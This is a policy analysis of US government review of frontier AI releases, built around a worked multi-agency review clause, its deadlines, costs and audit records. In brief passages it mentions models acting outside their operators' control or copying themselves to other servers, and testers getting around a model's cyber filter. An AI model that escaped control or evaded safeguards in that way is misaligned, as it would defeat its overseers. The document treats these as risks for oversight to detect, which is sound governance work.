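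The FRONTIER Act might also face a challenge, even though it does not require preapproval. Its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the section itself and to the Secretary's authority, but it may not let a developer immediately argue that a particular order violated its right to speak. If the developer had to wait 45 days for a final order, a judge might find the delay too long.

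### Old statutes and new powers

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied it in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), rejecting a plan that would have used an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity production away from coal. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the Court held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine.

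A general licensing system for frontier models that relied on export law alone would invite the same objection. Congress wrote that law to control what leaves the country, and requiring a license for every American release would go far beyond that. Trump's June order disclaims such a system in a clause that *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers the order's most important. The government has a stronger argument for restricting foreigners' access to a single model, because export control is an explicit power and some justices doubt that the doctrine applies to national security.

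The doctrine limits what agencies can read into a statute, but Congress can still grant a power in plain words. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy the doctrine because it expressly lets Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. If a statute told Commerce only to "coordinate" with the NSA, however, a court would probably not find that Congress had given the NSA a veto over a major industry's products. To make the NSA's agreement mandatory, a drafter should write that Commerce may not act without it.

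## Drafting a review clause for frontier AI: a worked example

A drafter who wants several agencies to examine a frontier model has to settle about a dozen points, including which models count and what a court may do. The clause below is a plain-language illustration, not the text of any bill, and covers only releases by private developers.

### The clause

1. A developer must notify the Commerce Department before it gives outsiders access to a model or publishes its weights, if the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or passes a published capability test. Later training counts toward the total, and so do other models in the same product. Commerce updates the test every six months.
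2. Commerce decides whether the developer may release the model and on what terms. A developer may not release it otherwise.
3. The NSA reports whether the model would help attackers break into well-defended networks. HHS reports whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI reports whether it might act outside its operators' control. Each agency must also report any other serious danger it finds.
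4. The developer gives each agency access to the model with its safeguards on and off. Each agency runs its own tests and records a provisional answer before it sees the other agencies' answers or the developer's conclusions.
5. Each agency answers in writing that it has no objection, that the developer should first make stated changes, or that the developer should not release the model. Nobody outside the agency may edit the answer. Commerce may overrule an objection to a hosted model if the Secretary signs a reply to it. Commerce may not allow the publication of weights unless all three agencies agree.
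6. The agencies have 10 days from a complete notice to clear the model or ask for a full review. Full reviews run at the same time and last 30 days. An agency may take another 15 days, once, if it names the test it needs to finish. Commerce then has 5 days to decide.
7. If an agency misses its deadline, Commerce decides on a hosted model without it. If Commerce misses its own, the developer may release a hosted model. A ban on publishing weights, including one that results from a missing answer, lapses after 10 days unless the government has asked a court to uphold it.
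8. The head of an agency that Commerce overrules may appeal to the president within 3 days, and the release waits. If the president does not act within 5 days, Commerce's decision stands.
9. If new evidence shows that a released model is an immediate danger, Commerce may restrict it at once. Within 3 days, it must ask the three agencies, CISA and the developer about the danger and about who is losing access. The restriction ends after 14 days unless Commerce renews it in a decision that responds to their answers.
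10. Commerce publishes the dates, the outcome and the unclassified reasons within 30 days of a decision. Congress gets the classified reasons, and an explanation from any agency that missed a deadline.
11. The developer gets an unclassified summary of the evidence and may challenge a refusal, condition or restriction in the federal appeals court in Washington.
12. Commerce pays for the other agencies' work from a fund that Congress provides. The clause expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

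### Which models count and who decides

The clause adds a capability test to its computing-power threshold. Computing power alone would be the simplest trigger, since a developer can measure and predict it before training starts, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can stay just under the threshold, use better algorithms or add capabilities through later training that uses little compute.

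Trump's June order uses a classified threshold instead, so developers cannot tell for themselves whether a model is covered. De Mooy points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A public threshold makes evasion easier, but the agencies can still use classified tests once they have the model.

When Commerce updates the test, it should ask the other agencies for comments. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) advises agencies to explain why when they reject another agency's substantive feedback on a draft rule.

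The NSA is the main alternative to Commerce as lead agency. It has more expertise in cyberattacks, but as lead it would both judge the danger and decide on the release, and it is less accountable to the public than a civilian department. Commerce also promotes exports, which is one reason to require answers from outside the department.

CAISI belongs to Commerce, so the clause provides no second agency for the question of loss of control. The Energy Department could answer that question more independently, but CAISI has tested more unreleased models. CAISI may also be losing what independence it has. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross. The ban on editing answers would prevent changes to CAISI's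 wording, but it would not protect the agency's director from being removed.

### Questions and evidence

The clause asks each agency a separate question because, if it asked them all whether the model is safe, it would be hard to tell which agency had missed a danger. Each agency must also report any other serious danger it notices, in case the questions leave gaps.

Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do if someone got around them. It would be cheaper for all three agencies to rely on a single file of the developer's own results, but they might then all make the same mistake.

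Giving three agencies their own copies of an unreleased model would also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that malicious actors might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models. The agencies could instead share one secure government site, where the NSA could also test the model with classified attacks without the developer watching.

### The force of an answer and the deadline

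The clause requires agreement from all three agencies only for open-weight releases. Requiring it for every release would be simpler, but would let a single agency block a hosted model that Commerce could withdraw the same day. For hosted models, the Secretary can overrule the NSA only by signing a reply that Congress can read.

De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes, each with written reasons: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay, or restriction under a named legal authority. The clause allows much the same outcomes. It excludes a delay with no end date, which is probably the outcome developers fear most.

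The 30-day limit for a full review matches the June order. The Congressional Research Service notes that this may be too short to identify every risk, and no published evidence establishes how long a thorough test takes. A 90-day limit would allow more testing, but easy cases might then take 90 days too. The clause is meant to gain time by starting the review early, with a near-final model, and by allowing an extension only for a named test.

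If silence counted as refusal, an agency could stop a release by leaving the file unread. The clause instead allows hosted models to be released if the agency doesn't respond, even though some will reach the public without a complete review. That risk is too great for open weights, but an indefinite ban would probably violate the First Amendment, so the government gets 10 days to go to court.

### Disputes, emergencies, publication and courts

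In export licensing, disagreements go through three committees and can take 51 days to resolve after the departments respond. The clause allows 8 days and one appeal, because the president can overrule everyone involved anyway. An agency's objection stays on file even if it loses the appeal.

In an emergency, the clause lets Commerce act first but requires it to find out within three days who has lost access. Consulting first would be safer for users who depend on the model but more dangerous if an attack had already begun. The clause also prevents officials from reopening a clearance without new evidence.

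Publishing every opinion in full would help outsiders most, but it could also help attackers and might lead officials to write more cautiously. De Mooy suggests that classification should cover technical findings but not whether a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. Congress has had trouble getting even that basic information. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

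Export law mostly bars court review, which makes decisions faster and mistakes harder to correct. The clause lets the developer sue, but not people who think a release is too dangerous. Officials could therefore be sued for refusing a model but not for clearing one, so some might lean toward clearing. Letting everyone sue would correct that bias, but a competitor could use a lawsuit to delay a rival's launch.

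### One release, from May to July

Suppose a developer plans to open a hosted model to partners on June 1 and to the public on July 1. It notifies Commerce on May 1 and hands over a near-final version.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| May 1 | The developer files a complete notice and records June 1 as its planned release date |
| May 11 | All three agencies ask for a full review |
| June 10 | HHS has no objection, CAISI asks for better activity logs, and the NSA asks for a fix because its testers got around the cyber filter |
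| June 15 | Commerce allows a release to vetted partners and says that public release can follow once the filter passes a retest |
| June 16 | Hospitals, banks and other partners get access |
| June 30 | The new filter passes |
| July 1 | The developer opens the model to the public |

The partners wait 15 days longer than planned, with no delay for the public. If the agencies had worked one after another, Commerce's deadline to decide would have come 60 days later, on August 14, after the last review ended on August 9.

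If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the NSA's objection would stop it on June 15. The government would then have until June 25 to ask a court to uphold the ban.

### What a month or three months of waiting costs

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in mid-2026 that this length doubles about every four months. With a doubling time of 122 days:

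growth = 2^(days ÷ 122)

That gives about 1.2-fold growth in 30 days and 1.7-fold in 90. If the best models can complete 10-hour tasks when a review starts, then on this trend they would complete tasks of about 12 hours by the end of one 30-day review and 17 hours by the end of three consecutive reviews. With a doubling time of three months, growth would be about 1.3-fold in 30 days and 2-fold in 90. The measure relies mainly on software tasks, so it is a poor guide to how fast biological risks grow.

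A model that was ahead of the field in May may look ordinary in August. Competitors under the same rule lose the same time, so the rule affects relative positions less. The clause applies only when outsiders get access, so the developer can keep using the model internally. This lets it continue its research but leaves the risks of internal use unreviewed.

Delaying a new model keeps it from attackers as well as from defenders at a hospital or bank, but attackers can use stolen, foreign or open-weight models that continue to improve. Another 60 days gives attackers more time to find flaws before defenders can search for the same flaws with the new model. Early access for vetted partners reduces this disadvantage.

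Rivals not covered by the rule gain the most from a slow review. If a foreign developer is four months behind, a 30-day delay cuts the American lead in available products to about three months, and a 90-day delay cuts it to about one.

The same growth makes old tests unreliable. The measure would grow eightfold over a year, so a capability test that only the best models passed in January might catch almost every new model by December. Commerce therefore updates the test every six months.

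### The people and money available

CAISI's $10 million budget has not changed since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million, while the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though he has said CAISI probably needs closer to $100 million.

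If 12 models a year each needed a full 30-day review, CAISI would be reviewing a model almost all the time. Releases tend to cluster, so it would need at least two teams. Two teams of ten people at $300,000 per person would cost $6 million a year, or 60% of the 2026 budget, before any spending on computers. This is a rough estimate, and the staffing and salary figures are assumptions. The NSA and HHS would also need their own teams.

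Hiring is also difficult. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told Congress that good testers can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty". Those testers would know the technology well, but many would come from the companies whose models they test and might hope to return.

The other agencies' capacity is uncertain. The NSA's budget and staff numbers are classified. HHS has no role in the June order and would probably have to build a testing team. CISA, which would answer only in emergencies, has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The administration has proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million, though GovExec expected Congress to change the plan significantly (*Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*, 2026). Even Kratsios's office, which may soon supervise CAISI staff,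 had a budget of only $8 million in 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

In Recommendation 2012-5, ACUS advised that an agency required to consult others should help pay for joint technical work where it can. The clause does this through a separate fund, so the NSA doesn't have to choose between reviewing a model and doing its other work. Commerce could still use the money as leverage, for example by paying late, so Congress should fix each agency's share.

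### The agreement behind the clause

A statute can't settle every practical detail, such as which computers the agencies use or what counts as a successful break-in, so the agencies would need a written agreement. ACUS recommends that such agreements allocate responsibilities, set out how to handle disputes, include measures of progress, and have an end date or regular reviews. It also suggests naming one official to manage the agreement, and publishing it unless disclosure would harm interests such as national security.

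GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) lists eight practices for agencies working together. They include agreeing on common terms, identifying a leader, deciding how to pay for the work and involving people with different expertise. Common terms matter here because "loss of control" could mean a model that disobeys one instruction or one that copies itself to another company's servers. GAO based the practices on earlier audits, published research, and interviews with specialists and senior officials. These sources are good evidence of what experienced people find useful, but they don't establish that agencies following the practices make better decisions.

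Some of the specialists recommended starting with small successes. The three agencies could first review a model that is already public, so a missed deadline would not delay anyone, and compare their findings.

Recommendation 2012-5 also encourages agencies to consult before their positions become fixed and to set up joint teams that produce and analyze data together. Early consultation fits the clause well, but joint teams fit less well because they risk sharing blind spots. The agencies could develop tools jointly but have separate staff run the tests and write the answers.

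### Signs of failure

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies repeatedly use the 15-day extension | The models are unusually complex | Whether each agency ran the test it named, and whether the result changed its answer |
| The agencies' opinions are nearly identical | The evidence was clear | Whether the provisional answers came from different tests |
| No release ever changes | Developers fix problems before they notify Commerce | Whether earlier versions had dangers that the developer fixed in time for the review |
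| Commerce staff work on the other agencies' opinions | The agencies lack specialists | Who ran the tests, who wrote the answer and who will decide on their next promotion |
| Many models fall just below the trigger | Developers chose a cheaper design | Whether customers use several of them together |

The last sign is the easiest to miss. A developer could train three models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each and sell them as one system. None would reach the trigger alone, but the clause counts them together, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the developer instead sold them separately and left customers to connect them, the capability test would have to catch that.

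Officials could also test the reviewers. CAISI might add a known weakness to an older model and submit it to the NSA without saying where the weakness is. A few such trials a year would give rough error rates. Outside experts would have to prepare the trials that test CAISI.

### Records an auditor would need

ACUS suggested in 2012 that an office such as GAO should assess the costs and benefits of consultation between agencies. For this clause, an auditor would need these records for each model:

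- the developer's planned release date, recorded in the notice before anyone knows how the review will go
- the dates on which the notice was complete, each agency got access, testing began and each answer arrived, with every extension and who asked for it
- the developer's own list of known dangers and planned fixes
- each agency's provisional and final answers, with the tests behind them
- the changes each agency requested, whether the developer made them and how the model did in a retest
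- any objection that Commerce overruled, with the Secretary's reply
- staff hours and money spent by each agency and the developer
- serious incidents in the year after release, including any that the agencies had failed to predict

The delay is the time between the planned and actual release dates, minus any days when the developer wasn't ready. In the example, the delay for the partners is 15 days, although 45 days passed between notice and decision. Developers might record an unrealistically early planned date to make the government look slow, so an auditor should compare that date with internal schedules.

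To measure the benefit, the auditor would look for dangers that the developer and Commerce had missed. If the NSA's log shows that its testers got around the filter on May 20, and the developer hadn't described the weakness in its notice, the review found something new. If the developer had already described it there and promised a fix by June 1, the partners probably waited 15 days for a repair they would have had anyway.
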